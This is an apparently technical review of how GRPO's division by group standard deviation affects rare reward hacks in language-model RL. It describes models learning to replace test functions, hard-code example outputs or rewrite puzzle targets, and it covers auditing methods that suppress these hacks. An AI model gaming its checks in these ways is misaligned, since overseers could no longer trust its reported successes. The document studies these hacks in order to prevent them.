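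Their answer to the overlap problem is a variant called IS-GRPO, which picks prompts with probability proportional to σ and then applies the normalized update. The σ in this probability cancels the σ in the update's denominator, so the average update points along the gradient of the average pass rate, as Liu and colleagues require. The objection therefore applies to normalization combined with uniform sampling of prompts. The variant would also seldom draw a prompt whose only passes are rare exploits. With exact standard deviations, it would pick a prompt with a 0.1% pass rate about one sixteenth as often as one with a 50% pass rate. In practice the program has to estimate σ from past rollouts, and a prompt with no recorded pass would look the same as one with no possible pass.

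### Experiments that isolate σ

Unlike the Dr. GRPO comparisons, the experiments of Ge and colleagues change only the normalization. Every version subtracts the mean of a group of 8 rollouts, then either divides by the group's standard deviation, divides by the whole batch's, or skips the division.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, group normalization pulled ahead after the first 100 iterations. By iteration 300, its training accuracy was about 3 percentage points above the version without division on the easy problems and about 7 points above it on the hard ones. The gap later narrowed but did not close. Batch normalization changes the overall scale without favoring any question, so larger updates alone can't explain group normalization's lead over it.

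Difficulty weighting should produce gains on hard problems, but these gains are large for groups of 8, where the weighting differs between prompts by a factor of at most about 1.4. The accuracy figures come from the training problems, so they measure how fast the model learned those problems, not how well it does on new ones.

Results were mixed at 7 billion parameters. With training on harder MATH problems, group normalization again led on AMC, a competition benchmark outside the training data, but that evaluation used a single random seed. The statistical tie at this size, over three seeds, came with a training set that the model could already mostly solve. In the abstract of the paper's conference version, Ge and colleagues had claimed that normalization "consistently improves stability and convergence". The revised text limits this claim to training sets whose prompts still differ in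 reward variance.

In Bay and Yearick's simulation, normalization also does better on the hardest prompts, with a final pass rate of 0.99 against 0.88 without it, but part of that gap may come from larger updates overall. In groups of 8, normalization about doubles the average update even on a prompt with a 50% pass rate, from 0.875 to 1.86 in the units of the table above. The simulation applies the sampled gradients directly, without an optimizer such as Adam to even out the difference. A fair test of difficulty weighting would give the unnormalized rule a higher learning rate to compensate.

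The division may also have a drawback that accuracy doesn't measure. Ge and colleagues cite Bereket and Leskovec, who found that removing the division can make a model's stated probabilities more accurate, but with slower training.

### Favoring hard prompts on purpose

Thrampoulidis and colleagues treat difficulty weighting as a design choice. A developer can pick any smooth function F of the pass rate as the objective and get the matching advantage by multiplying the centered advantage by F′(p̂), the slope of F at the group's share of passes. F = p gives the advantages of Dr. GRPO, and F = 2 arcsin √p gives those of GRPO. Some other choices favor hard prompts far more than GRPO does.

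One example is Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K attempts passes, which is a common way to evaluate programming models. Its gradient is K(1−p)^(K−1) times the gradient of the pass rate p. For K = 8, this weight is 5.6 at a pass rate of 5% and 0.06 at 50%, because a model that solves a prompt half the time will almost always solve it at least once in eight attempts. Training for Pass@K therefore requires strong difficulty weighting, and the objection of Liu and colleagues does not apply.

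A milder version multiplies GRPO's advantages by 1−p̂, the share of failures. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that in large groups this adds a term to the arcsine objective that is highest at a pass rate of 50%, which they interpret as a safeguard against overfitting the training prompts. They also note that Moonshot AI used the same factor to sample hard prompts more often when training its reasoning model Kimi 1.5.

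These choices make the exploit problem worse. With the extra factor of 1−p̂, a lone pass in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.63, which is 7.3 times the 0.5 that each pass gets in an evenly split group. With plain GRPO, the ratio is 3.87. The lone-pass group's update factor, 0.227, nearly equals the even split's 0.25. A developer who weights training toward hard prompts therefore depends more on the verifier being accurate on those prompts.

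### Whether silent groups matter more than normalization

Xiong and colleagues conclude that normalization matters little and that GRPO gets most of its gain from ignoring groups in which every rollout fails. They compared GRPO with Reinforce, which weights each rollout by its reward, on about 860,000 mathematics problems. The reward was +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure. The table gives the average accuracy on three benchmarks.

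| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej (Reinforce without silent groups) | 56.4 | 28.5 |
| RAFT++ (trains on passing rollouts only) | 56.1 | 27.6 |

Reinforce performs as well as GRPO once training leaves out the groups in which all rollouts pass or all fail. This is because when every rollout fails, Reinforce gives each one a weight of −1, which pushes the model away from all of them, with no passing rollout to push it toward. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so these weights become zero.

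GRPO ignores all-fail groups because it subtracts the mean reward, and dividing by σ contributes nothing to this. Dr. GRPO also subtracts the mean, so it ignores the same groups. Scoring a failure as 0 would prevent the damage to Reinforce too, since an all-fail group would then have no weight. The result therefore gives little reason to keep the division, and if anything it supports removing it, as Liu and colleagues propose.

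It is weak evidence about difficulty weighting, however, because Xiong and colleagues sampled only 4 rollouts per prompt for GRPO. In groups of that size, the average weight varies by just 7% between a 50% pass rate and a pass rate near zero. The division therefore multiplies the average update by a nearly constant factor of about 2.2, which the AdamW optimizer they used largely cancels. A small effect is expected for groups of 4, and is little evidence about groups of 16 or 64.

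In the comparison, Reinforce with silent groups removed gives no bonus for rarity. Every pass gets a weight of +1, however many other rollouts in its group pass. A lone exploit among 16 rollouts would get +1 instead of +3.87. The 15 failures would get −1 each instead of −0.26, so nearly all the weight in the group would go toward discouraging failed attempts, including honest ones.

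## Training experiments on group size and rare passes

In runs with real language models, using more rollouts per prompt can make hacking take over sooner, which is consistent with the arithmetic. But the runs with more rollouts also had larger batches, so they don't separate the effect of sampling an exploit more often from the effect of reinforcing it more strongly when it is sampled. Experiments on lucky guesses and on very large rewards are weaker evidence about rare exploits than they seem.

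### Earlier hacking with more rollouts per prompt

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict, before training starts, when a model will begin to hack most of the time. They collected 325 GRPO runs on LeetCode programming problems, covering 33 combinations of settings and more than 19 million rollouts. They used the open Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters.

In 305 of the runs, the model could replace the tests. The prompt mentioned a `run_tests()` function that would evaluate the solution but did not show its code. If the model wrote its own `run_tests()`, the checker ran that function and accepted the result. In the other 20 runs, the checker also accepted any program that passed the example tests printed in the prompt, so a program could pass by hard-coding their answers. A pass earned a reward of 3, and code that compiled earned another 0.5, as in the programming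 environment of Li and colleagues.

Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts hack. Their "hack" label covers more than exploits, because it includes any rollout whose `run_tests()` is weaker than the real tests, even if the solution is correct or the rollout doesn't pass.

They found that raising the number of rollouts per prompt from the usual 16 to as many as 64 can make hacking start earlier. They attribute this to the larger group's higher chance of including a rare hack, which training can then reinforce.

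The batch grew along with the groups. Each step used 16 prompts by default, so 16, 32 and 64 rollouts per prompt mean 256, 512 and 1,024 rollouts per step. If every rollout has a 0.1% chance of being an exploit, the chance that a step contains at least one rises from 23% to 40% and then 64%. Using 64 prompts with 16 rollouts each would also raise it to 64%. The result therefore supports the sampling argument for larger batches, but not specifically for larger groups.

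The advantage probably changed as well. Deng and colleagues do not list division by σ, the group's standard deviation, among their settings, but they trained with verl, which divides by default. To mirror GRPO, their simulator also weights each rollout by its reward minus the group mean, divided by σ. Going from 16 rollouts to 64 doubles the average push per step on a 0.1% exploit with this division, but barely changes it otherwise. The normalized arithmetic therefore predicts an earlier onset, but a larger batch could also cause one by making the gradient less noisy, because Adam-family optimizers then move the model further for the same average push.

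To isolate the effect of group size, a developer could compare 16 prompts of 16 rollouts with 4 prompts of 64, which use the same compute per step. The recipes with 32 and 64 rollouts per prompt in the main evaluation add rollouts without removing prompts, so their batches are also larger.

Repeated runs of the same recipe also differed a great deal. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight recipes ten times, then used five runs to predict the median onset of the other five. The prediction was off by 40% on average with 32 rollouts per prompt and by 22% with 64. Comparing one run at each group size could easily put the group sizes in the wrong order. The toy calculation also suggests this scatter, because a run may or may not sample its first few exploits early.

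The simulator tracks the probability that each prompt produces a correct answer, a hack or something else, and learns how the sampled results change those probabilities. Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict onset under the eight recipes for the larger model. Its median onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for the five real runs.

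### The starting rate is only one cause

Deng and colleagues measured how often each starting model hacked before training, using up to 1,024 rollouts per prompt. A model that hacked more often at the start could still take substantially longer to reach onset, and one that hacked very little could find the exploit and amplify it quickly. Changing the learning rate, the number of rollouts or the order of the prompts also led the same starting model to reach onset at very different times.

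The learning rate had a large effect. At a rate of 0.00003 instead of 0.00007, the simulator and the five real runs both predicted the median onset exactly. The most likely reason is that few, if any, of those runs reached onset, because Deng and colleagues record the last step as the onset for runs that never reach it.

Hacking took over earlier when training began with the easiest problems than under many other prompt orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that starting with easy problems leaves the hard ones for later, when few correct rollouts compete with the exploits. The arithmetic supports this explanation, though they did not test it separately. In a group of 16, a 25% honest pass rate cuts an exploit's average advantage from 3.87 to 1.65. They used the simulator to choose four other orders, and in real training hacking began 96.6% later on average under these than under the four standard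 orders. Accuracy on honest solutions before the onset was also 4.7% higher in relative terms.

In the runs with visible example tests, hard-coding eventually dominated, even though clear cases of it were at first much rarer than ordinary wrong programs among the rollouts that passed only the examples. This may be because hard-coding works the same way on many problems, so the model can learn to repeat it, whereas an ordinary wrong program passes only when its particular mistake happens not to matter on the examples.

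An experiment in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) varied little except the starting rate. The company asked a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a specific word. Each run lasted 100 steps with a batch of 128 rollouts.

| Rewarded word | Share of answers with the word before training | Expected uses in the first batch | Steps until half of answers use it |
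|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 2 | 18 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 |
| whisper | 83.59% | 107 | 0 |

Rarer words took longer to spread, but even "Tuesday" appeared in almost half of the answers when the run ended. Prime Intellect concludes that rare hacks spread more slowly, but that no hack is rare enough to be harmless.

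The lowest starting rates are very uncertain. All six published rates match multiples of 1/640, which suggests that the company counted words in 640 answers. "Tuesday" would then have appeared once and "ocean" three times. One appearance in 640 answers is consistent with a true rate from 0.004% to 0.9%, so the order of the three rarest words could be partly chance. The experiment also doesn't show the effect of group size or of dividing by σ, because neither varied.

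These results are compatible with those of Deng and colleagues. The starting rate predicts the speed of hacking fairly well when everything else is the same, but poorly when models, learning rates and prompts also differ.

Competition from honest rewards also slowed the exploit in Prime Intellect's runs. In another test, the model earned a visible reward for meeting writing constraints and a hidden one for using the word "silver". When the visible reward required passing every constraint, the model almost never earned it, and half of its answers contained "silver" by step 38. With only the easiest constraint active, the model earned the full visible reward from the start, and "silver" reached half of the answers at step 47. With seven constraints and credit for each one, the visible reward could still improve, and "silver" took 77 steps to reach half of the answers. In the first two cases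 the visible reward hardly varied, so the hidden word was the main difference between rollouts. The variance of the hidden reward peaked within two steps of the point where half the answers used the word, as the formula for σ predicts.

For very rare exploits, the total number of rollouts in a run matters most. *Reward hacking indicators*, a research post by the nonprofit AI laboratory EleutherAI, proposes comparing the probability of a hack with that number. In *SimHack*, the 4-billion-parameter runs with replaceable tests averaged 193 steps, or about 49,000 rollouts at the default batch size. An exploit with a probability of one in a million per rollout would have about a 5% chance of appearing at least once in such a run. EleutherAI notes that such small probabilities are hard to estimate because many different texts can carry out a hack.

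Learning to exploit one problem may also do little to help a model exploit the next. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen models learned to hack very slowly under reinforcement learning unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. The researchers suspect that Qwen 3 models do not carry a tendency to hack from one problem to another, and their dataset spread 26 types of exploit over about 750 coding problems. In most of the runs by Deng and colleagues, the same replacement of `run_tests()` worked throughout the problem set. A trick that works on every problem gets many more chances to be sampled and reinforced than each of 26 tricks that work on only a few.

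### Lucky guesses

GRPO gives a lucky guess the same advantage as an exploit if each is the only pass in a group of the same size. Wang and colleagues use the example of a multiple-choice question with four options. Guessing passes a quarter of the time, so a group of 16 guesses has four passes on average. If only one of the 16 rollouts passes, the group has done worse than guessing would on average, but GRPO still gives that rollout an advantage of 3.87.

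They split the pass rate into two sources:

p = r + (1−r)g,

where r is the probability that the model reasons its way to the answer and g is the probability that it passes in some other way, such as a guess. The share of passes that come from reasoning is r/p. If the model reasons correctly 10% of the time and otherwise guesses among four options, p is 0.325 and reasoning accounts for 31% of the passes. Wang and colleagues call the part of the training signal that comes from the other passes the spurious advantage.

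A lone pass is uncommon when guessing works a quarter of the time, but more common when the answers are short numbers. If all 16 rollouts guess a whole number from −10 to 10, each passes with probability 1/21, and about two thirds of the groups with any pass have exactly one.

Their remedy, SignBalance, gives every pass an advantage of +1, however many other rollouts pass. Each failure gets −k/(G−k), where k is the pass count, so the advantages in a mixed group still sum to zero. The update follows from the same steps as before. The k passes contribute k times their mean score, the failures contribute −k times theirs, and dividing by G gives

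update = (k/G) × (mean score of passes − mean score of failures).

The table compares the rules for a group of 16.

| Passes k | Advantage of a pass and a failure, GRPO | Advantage of a pass and a failure, SignBalance | Update factor, GRPO | Update factor, Dr. GRPO | Update factor, SignBalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87, −0.26 | +1, −0.07 | 0.242 | 0.059 | 0.063 |
| 8 | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
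| 15 | +0.26, −3.87 | +1, −15 | 0.242 | 0.059 | 0.938 |

With SignBalance, the update from a lone pass is about a quarter the size of GRPO's and nearly the same as Dr. GRPO's. The weight on a pass doesn't depend on the mix of passes and failures, but the weight on a failure does, although Wang and colleagues describe both as independent of it. A single failure among 15 passes gets a weight of −15, nearly four times what GRPO gives it. In large groups, SignBalance weights a gain in the pass rate by 1/(1−p), which is largest for prompts that the model almost always solves.

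They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on about 7,500 MATH problems with groups of 16, and tested it on eight mathematics benchmarks. In four of these, the correct answer comes from a small set, as in multiple choice. The table gives average scores for all eight, for these four, and for the other four.

| Method | All eight | Small set of answers | Open answers |
|---|---|---|---|
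| Untrained model | 33.02 | 37.46 | 28.59 |
| Dr. GRPO | 34.23 | 38.56 | 29.91 |
| GRPO | 34.24 | 38.53 | 29.95 |
| DAPO | 36.27 | 42.80 | 29.74 |
| SignBalance | 36.61 | 43.07 | 30.14 |

Nearly all of SignBalance's gain over GRPO came from the benchmarks with few possible answers, as Wang and colleagues expected. But Dr. GRPO scored the same as GRPO, even though it gives a lone pass among 16 rollouts an advantage of 0.94, about a quarter of GRPO's. If the large advantage of a lucky guess were the main problem, as Wang and colleagues' explanation implies, Dr. GRPO should have done better. Its update factor for a lone pass is also almost equal to SignBalance's, so SignBalance's gain more likely comes from groups with many passes, where the two methods differ most. DAPO, which changes clipping and sampling, got most of the same gain.

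Some of the differences are only a few questions. The SAT-Math and AMC scores are consistent with tests of 64 and 83 problems, with SignBalance solving four more than GRPO on each. Wang and colleagues also report the best checkpoint of each run, chosen by its average on these same benchmarks. This can inflate a result, because GRPO's scores on three of the benchmarks with few answers had a standard deviation of 2.69 points across late checkpoints. However, they show that SignBalance stayed ahead of GRPO through most of training. The gap was smaller with a 3-billion-parameter model, at 43.78 against 42.80.

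The test measures accuracy, not hacking. Training on MATH also offers little chance to learn multiple-choice guessing, because only 46 of about 7,400 problems list possible answers. In one example, the GRPO-trained model correctly found that the largest factor of 54,321 other than itself is 18,107, then chose the wrong letter. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a learned shortcut, but a small model could also have matched its answer to the wrong option by mistake.

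Guessing also can't spread as an exploit does, because its success rate stays low. A model that always answers "2" would be right on 2.69% of the MATH problems. Picking at random from the ten most common answers would be right about 2% of the time. Wang and colleagues put this at 20.6%, but that is the share of problems whose answer is among the ten. A model that learns to replace the tests, by contrast, can pass nearly every time.

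### Why GRPO resisted a very large reward

One set of experiments seems to contradict the arithmetic. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with two other algorithms on models that answer questions about images, and GRPO resisted hacking most consistently. RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts in the group from each rollout's reward but does not divide by σ, did worst overall.

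They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 500 questions, in groups of eight. The reward was designed to be exploited. An answer earned +5 if it contained one exact sentence of refusal, +1 if it only contained "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 otherwise. Answers longer than 15 words lost 0.5 for every five extra words. The reward did not depend on whether the question was harmless, so a model could maximize it by refusing everything. A much larger model then judged whether each answer to a separate set of test questions was a hack.

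| Algorithm | 2B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% across the three sizes | same range | same range |
| RLOO | 67–68% across the three sizes | same range | same range |
| DAPO | 67.2% | 48.5% | 45.5% |

Yao and colleagues explain that GRPO's normalization dilutes extreme rewards, while RLOO passes them on in full. That is true for their rewards but not for a pass-or-fail verifier, as the arithmetic shows. Suppose one rollout in a group of eight contains the exact sentence and the others are short ordinary answers.

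| Reward for the pass and the failures | Advantage of the lone pass, GRPO | Advantage of the lone pass, RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 2.65 | 1 |
| 5 and −1 | 2.65 | 6 |

The size of the reward gap between a pass and a failure cancels out of GRPO's advantage but not RLOO's, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. For a lone pass in a group of eight, a gap of 6 gives a standard deviation of 1.98, so the division shrinks the advantage. With a gap of 1, the standard deviation is at most 0.5 for any mix of passes and failures, so the division always enlarges the advantage. The two algorithms give a lone pass in a group of eight the same advantage when the gap is 2.65.

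The experiment also hardly tests the sampling of a rare exploit. Under these rules, an ordinary 100-word answer scores −9.5 and a brief apology scores +1, so most groups contain reward differences that favor shorter, more apologetic answers, even if no rollout contains the exact sentence. Training can therefore lead the model to the exploit in small steps. A pass-or-fail check gives no partial credit, so the model gets no signal toward a rare exploit until a rollout passes.

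σ was not the only difference between GRPO and RLOO either. Yao and colleagues put the penalty for drifting from the reference model inside RLOO's reward. In GRPO, the penalty is a separate term with a fixed weight, so it counts for more when normalization keeps the advantages small. This may have held the GRPO models closer to where they started.

A common exploit can come to dominate a model's answers without a large advantage. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the starting model passed the verifier on 69.5% of test answers but was correct on only 30.5%, so 56% of the accepted answers were already wrong. After GRPO training on 320 rollouts in groups of eight, it passed 99.4% of the time and was correct 2.2% of the time. The pattern held across all five random seeds. If six of eight rollouts pass, each pass gets an advantage of only 0.58, less than a sixth of what a lone pass gets in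 a group of 16.

### No test of σ alone on a rare exploit

No published run appears to change only the division by σ while the exploit is still rare. The closest studies each lack something.

Li and colleagues analyze advantages with and without dividing by the standard deviation, but their main training comparisons vary which passes are audited and what reward a caught hack gets. The exploit was also common from the start in their arithmetic environment, where the model can pass by rewriting the target number. At the first step, 25.4% of rollouts were hacks, about two in each group of eight.

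Removing GRPO's division by the group's spread can help when rewards are noisy. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as the true value of an answer plus noise. When answers are close in value, the division magnifies the noise. In the paper's experiments, removing it improved both quality and diversity when rewards came from a trained model, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free. The reward for a lone exploit is sparse but not noise-free. If all 16 answers fail to do the task, their true values are equal and the whole difference in reward is an error, which normalization multiplies by about 4.

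The closest result for a rare behavior involves correct formatting, which was rewarded on purpose, rather than an exploit. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call tools, with separate rewards for correct calls and correct formatting. The model used the correct format 4.74% of the time on the test benchmark before training. Averaged over five runs each, this rose to 76.33% after GRPO and fell to 0% after GRPO without the division by σ. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 30.18% with the division and 29.26% without it. A likely reason for the difference in formatting is that rollouts differing only in format have a small spread of rewards, and the division gives such groups more weight. The result fits the prediction that normalization favors behavior with a weak signal, but a competing reward also affected training.

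A direct test would start from a model with a measured exploit rate of about 0.1% and train it with and without division by the group's standard deviation, keeping the prompts, group size and number of rollouts the same. Each version would need its own tuned learning rate, because otherwise differences in update size could be mistaken for the effect of difficulty weighting. In the reward scheme of Deng and colleagues, for example, a pass earns 3 more than a failure that compiles, so even without the division, a lone exploit among 16 rollouts gets a centered advantage of 2.81 when the other 15 compile. Groups of 64 would show the effect more clearly than groups of 16, since in the toy calculation normalization speeds up the spread from 0.1% to 10% by a factor of 7.4 at 64 and 4.1 at 16. The test would also need many random seeds because results vary between repeated runs.

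## Checking the groups with the fewest passes first

An exploit's advantage depends on how many other rollouts in its group pass, and a training program can count those passes before anyone identifies the exploit. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li and colleagues use these counts to choose which passes to inspect more closely.

This approach assumes two verifiers. A weak one, such as a visible test, can run on every rollout, but a hack can fool it. A strong one, such as the full test suite, catches hacks but takes too much compute to run on every rollout. A check is one run of the strong verifier on one rollout that passed the weak one.

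*Verifier Errors in RLVR* argues that detecting hacking requires some outside check. A complete record of a training run's prompts, rollouts, verdicts and gradients has the same distribution whether all the accepted answers are right or some are wrong, because training depends on the weak verifier's verdicts, which are identical in both cases. A monitor with no other information about correctness would therefore raise the alarm equally often whether or not the model was hacking.

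### What reward a caught hack should get

Let a be the reward for a pass and b the reward for a well-formed failure. When a check exposes a hack, Li and colleagues change its reward from a to 2b − a, which they call the reflected penalty, rather than simply to b. The penalty is as far below b as a is above it. On their programming problems, a is 3.5 and b is 0.5, so a caught hack gets −2.5.

The table shows the difference for a group of 16 with four hacks and 12 well-formed failures, when the strong verifier checks all four passes.

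| Treatment of the four hacks | Their reward | Advantage of each hack | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 3.5 | +1.68 | −0.56 |
| Scored as failures | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Reflected penalty | −2.5 | −1.68 | +0.56 |

Scoring the hacks as failures makes all 16 rewards equal, so every advantage is zero. The reflected penalty reverses the sign of every advantage, so it also makes the 12 failed attempts slightly more likely.

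Dividing by σ cancels out the scale of the rewards, so the size of the penalty hardly matters in a group like this. Any reward below 0.5 gives the hacks an advantage of −1.68, and in one run a penalty of −0.25 also suppressed hacking. Without the division, only a reward of 2b − a exactly reverses the push.

The reversal is exact only if every rollout that fails the weak verifier earns b. When some failures are malformed, or some passes are honest, the advantages change by different amounts. But −2.5 is the lowest reward in the environment, so a caught hack never gets a positive advantage.

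### The value of one check

Li and colleagues measure the push on hacks by summing the advantages of the hacks in a group and dividing by the group size G. They call this the hack mass. If every pass in a group is a hack, the hack mass equals the group's update factor.

Let A be the advantage of each unchecked hack in a group with k passes, all of them hacks. With the sample standard deviation, A is √((G−1)(G−k)/(Gk)). The hack mass is kA/G before the checks and −kA/G after them, so k checks lower it by 2kA/G. Each check is therefore worth

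2A/G.

The table gives the values for groups of 16.

| Passes k, all hacks | Advantage of each hack | Hack mass of the group | Value per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 2.56 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 1.68 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| 12 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.03 |

The group with eight hacks has twice the hack mass of the group with one, but reversing it takes eight checks. Using eight checks on eight groups with one hack each lowers the total hack mass by 3.75, compared with 0.97 for the group with eight hacks.

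In low-pass auditing, the training program sorts the groups by pass count at each step. It checks every pass in each group, starting with the groups that have the fewest, until it has used a budget set as a fraction of all passes in the batch. If the next group doesn't fit in the remaining budget, the program checks the whole group with a probability that keeps the expected number of checks equal to the budget.

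Suppose a batch has four groups of 16 whose passes are all hacks, with pass counts of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The total hack mass is 1.46, and a budget of one third is enough to check five of the 15 passes. Low-pass auditing checks the groups with one and two passes, and checks the group with four passes half the time. The expected hack mass falls to −0.07, so training discourages the hack. If the program checked each group with a probability of one third, the expected hack mass would be 0.49. Random selection makes the expected hack mass negative only when the program checks more than half of the groups.

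Pass counts don't show which passes are hacks, and checking an honest pass changes nothing. Starting with the groups that have the fewest passes could therefore be wrong if lone passes were mostly honest and passes in groups with many passes were mostly hacks. But even if every pass in the groups with eight passes is a hack, checking a lone pass is worth more as long as at least 26% of lone passes are hacks.

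Li and colleagues prove that low-pass auditing minimizes expected hack mass within a class of rules, provided that the value per check doesn't rise with the pass count. Rules in this class check whole groups, choose them by pass count alone and give every caught hack the same reward. They also tested the ordering on saved rollouts from both of their environments, where groups mix hacks with honest passes. It was optimal within the class in 123 of 144 cases and very close to optimal in the others.

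Without division by σ, the order is the same but matters less. With a reward gap of 1 between a pass and a failure, the value per check becomes 2(G−k)/G². In a group of 16, that is 0.117 for a lone hack and 0.063 for each hack when there are eight. Checking the lone hack is then 1.9 times as valuable as checking one of the eight, compared with 3.9 times when the advantage is divided by σ.

### Results on programming problems

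Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems, with 16 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt. The model could hack by writing its own `run_tests()` function, as in the *SimHack* runs. Every run lasted 40 steps and started from step 80 of an earlier run without checks, when 24.2% of rollouts were hacks. The budget allowed the strong verifier to check 33% of passes for training. The verifier also labeled every rollout for measurement, but training did not use the labels outside the budget.

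The table gives results for the last ten steps, as ranges over three random seeds except for the single run without checks. The last column gives the total number of checks over all 40 steps, averaged across the seeds.

| Passes checked | Hacks | Rollouts that write their own tests | Checks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 98.3% | 0 |
| Single passes at random | 45.6–55.8% | 91–93% | about 2,650 |
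| Whole groups in random order | 36.3–51.7% | 84–95% | 2,575 |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | 0–0.2% | 0.1–0.4% | 1,353 |

Low-pass auditing removed the hack within about ten steps. It used about half as many checks as the random rules because the budget is a fraction of passes, and there were fewer passes as hacks disappeared. On held-out problems, 0.1% to 0.3% of answers were hacks after low-pass auditing, compared with 49% to 62% after auditing groups in random order. Accuracy on those problems showed no detectable difference.

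The larger advantage of hacks in low-pass groups was probably only part of the reason. Those groups also contained a higher share of hacks. In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of checks under low-pass auditing found a hack, compared with 44% to 46% under random order. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

Checking the groups with the fewest passes first worked only with the reflected penalty. When training checked the eight lowest-pass groups at each step but scored caught hacks as ordinary failures, 46.4% of late rollouts were hacks, no better than the 42.5% from checking eight random groups. With the reflected penalty, the same rule reduced hacking to 0.04%. Scoring hacks as failures only stopped the checked groups from reinforcing the hack, while unchecked groups with many passes kept reinforcing it. As the hack spread, the share of hacks in groups with at least 12 passes rose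 from about half to over 80%, and the rule doesn't check those groups.

Even checking every pass did not reliably prevent hacking without the reflected penalty. Across three seeds, the hacking rate ended at 21.1%, 1.4% and 8.4% when caught hacks earned the failure reward, and at zero with the reflected penalty. One reason may be that a rollout can solve the problem and also write its own tests. The strong verifier accepts such a rollout, so training reinforces the test-writing along with the solution.

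### Results on arithmetic puzzles

The other environment comes from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The model receives a set of numbers and a target, and must write an expression that uses each number once and equals the target. It edits two files, one with the puzzle and one with the test, so it can pass by changing the target or rewriting the test. Comparing the expression with the original puzzle gives an exact strong verifier that takes little compute.

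Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on these puzzles with 32 prompts and eight rollouts per prompt, again for 40 steps from a checkpoint where about a quarter of rollouts were hacks. With a budget to audit 28% of passes, the hack rate ended at 0.08% under low-pass auditing and 50.1% when groups were audited in random order, with one seed each. The model trained with low-pass auditing also solved 5.3 percentage points more of the held-out puzzles.

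The pass count is still a crude guide to which groups need checking. Li and colleagues also tried an oracle that had every strong verdict in advance and checked the groups whose advantages would change most. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposed this criterion for choosing which answers to label. The oracle matched low-pass auditing on hacking and accuracy with 648 checks instead of 1,403, mainly by skipping groups with nothing to correct. No developer could run this oracle, but its result shows that over half of the checks were avoidable in principle.

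### How dividing by σ breaks an unbiased correction

A standard way to estimate the effect of a full audit is to check each pass with probability p and multiply the correction by 1/p. On the arithmetic puzzles, a pass earns 1.2 and the reflected penalty is −0.8, so the correction is −2. With p = 0.28, a caught hack gets 1.2 − 2/0.28, or about −5.94. Averaged over the random choice of checks, each hack's reward is −0.8, the same as in a full audit.

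Without division by σ, the average update also matches the update from a full audit, because centered advantages are linear in the rewards. Dividing by σ breaks this match, because a caught hack's advantage can't fall below a fixed bound, however large its penalty.

If the program catches one hack in a group of four hacks and four well-formed failures, that hack gets an advantage of −2.42. The three uncaught hacks get +0.59 each, more than the +0.17 each failure gets. The table gives the expected hack mass of this group.

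| Method | With division by σ | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | +0.468 | +0.25 |
| Every pass checked | −0.468 | −0.25 |
| Random checks with enlarged corrections | +0.016 | −0.25 |

The training runs were consistent with this. Runs that used random checks with enlarged corrections ended with 0.8% hacks without the division and 19.1% with it, in one seed each.

Low-pass auditing worked with or without the division. Over three seeds on the arithmetic puzzles, it kept late hacking at or below 0.12% without the division, and the share of correct rollouts late in training was 4 to 11 points higher than with the division. However, the model generated 18% to 30% more tokens, and in one seed 18.7% of held-out answers were unreadable, nearly all because they hit the length limit.

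The enlarged corrections without division by σ match a full audit on average, and they did suppress hacking, but the resulting models solved 6 to 12 points fewer held-out puzzles than those trained with low-pass auditing. A related method, from a blog post by Sakib and two coauthors, corrects the advantages of whole groups after normalization, so the division doesn't bias it. It ended 8 to 11.5 points behind low-pass auditing. A full audit stayed within about two points of low-pass auditing, which used 28% as many checks. The loss therefore seems to come from the randomness of the corrections, though Li and colleagues have not identified which part of that randomness causes it.

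*Verifier Errors in RLVR* keeps the weak verifier's reward and adds a separate correction that pushes the model away from hacks found by random checks. In its digit-replacement task, checking a quarter of accepted answers raised final accuracy from 2.2% to 95.2%. When Li and colleagues tried a version on the arithmetic puzzles, hacking rose to 64.8%. They had to adapt the method because the original rule collapsed the model within one step, so their result is weak evidence against the original.

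### Predicting a run from its starting checkpoint

The hack mass can be calculated before training begins. Li and colleagues sampled rollouts for about 1,000 prompts from each run's starting checkpoint, applied the auditing rule to them and added up the hack mass. They predicted that hacking would fall below 2% by the last ten steps if the total was negative, and would stay at 10% or more if it was positive.

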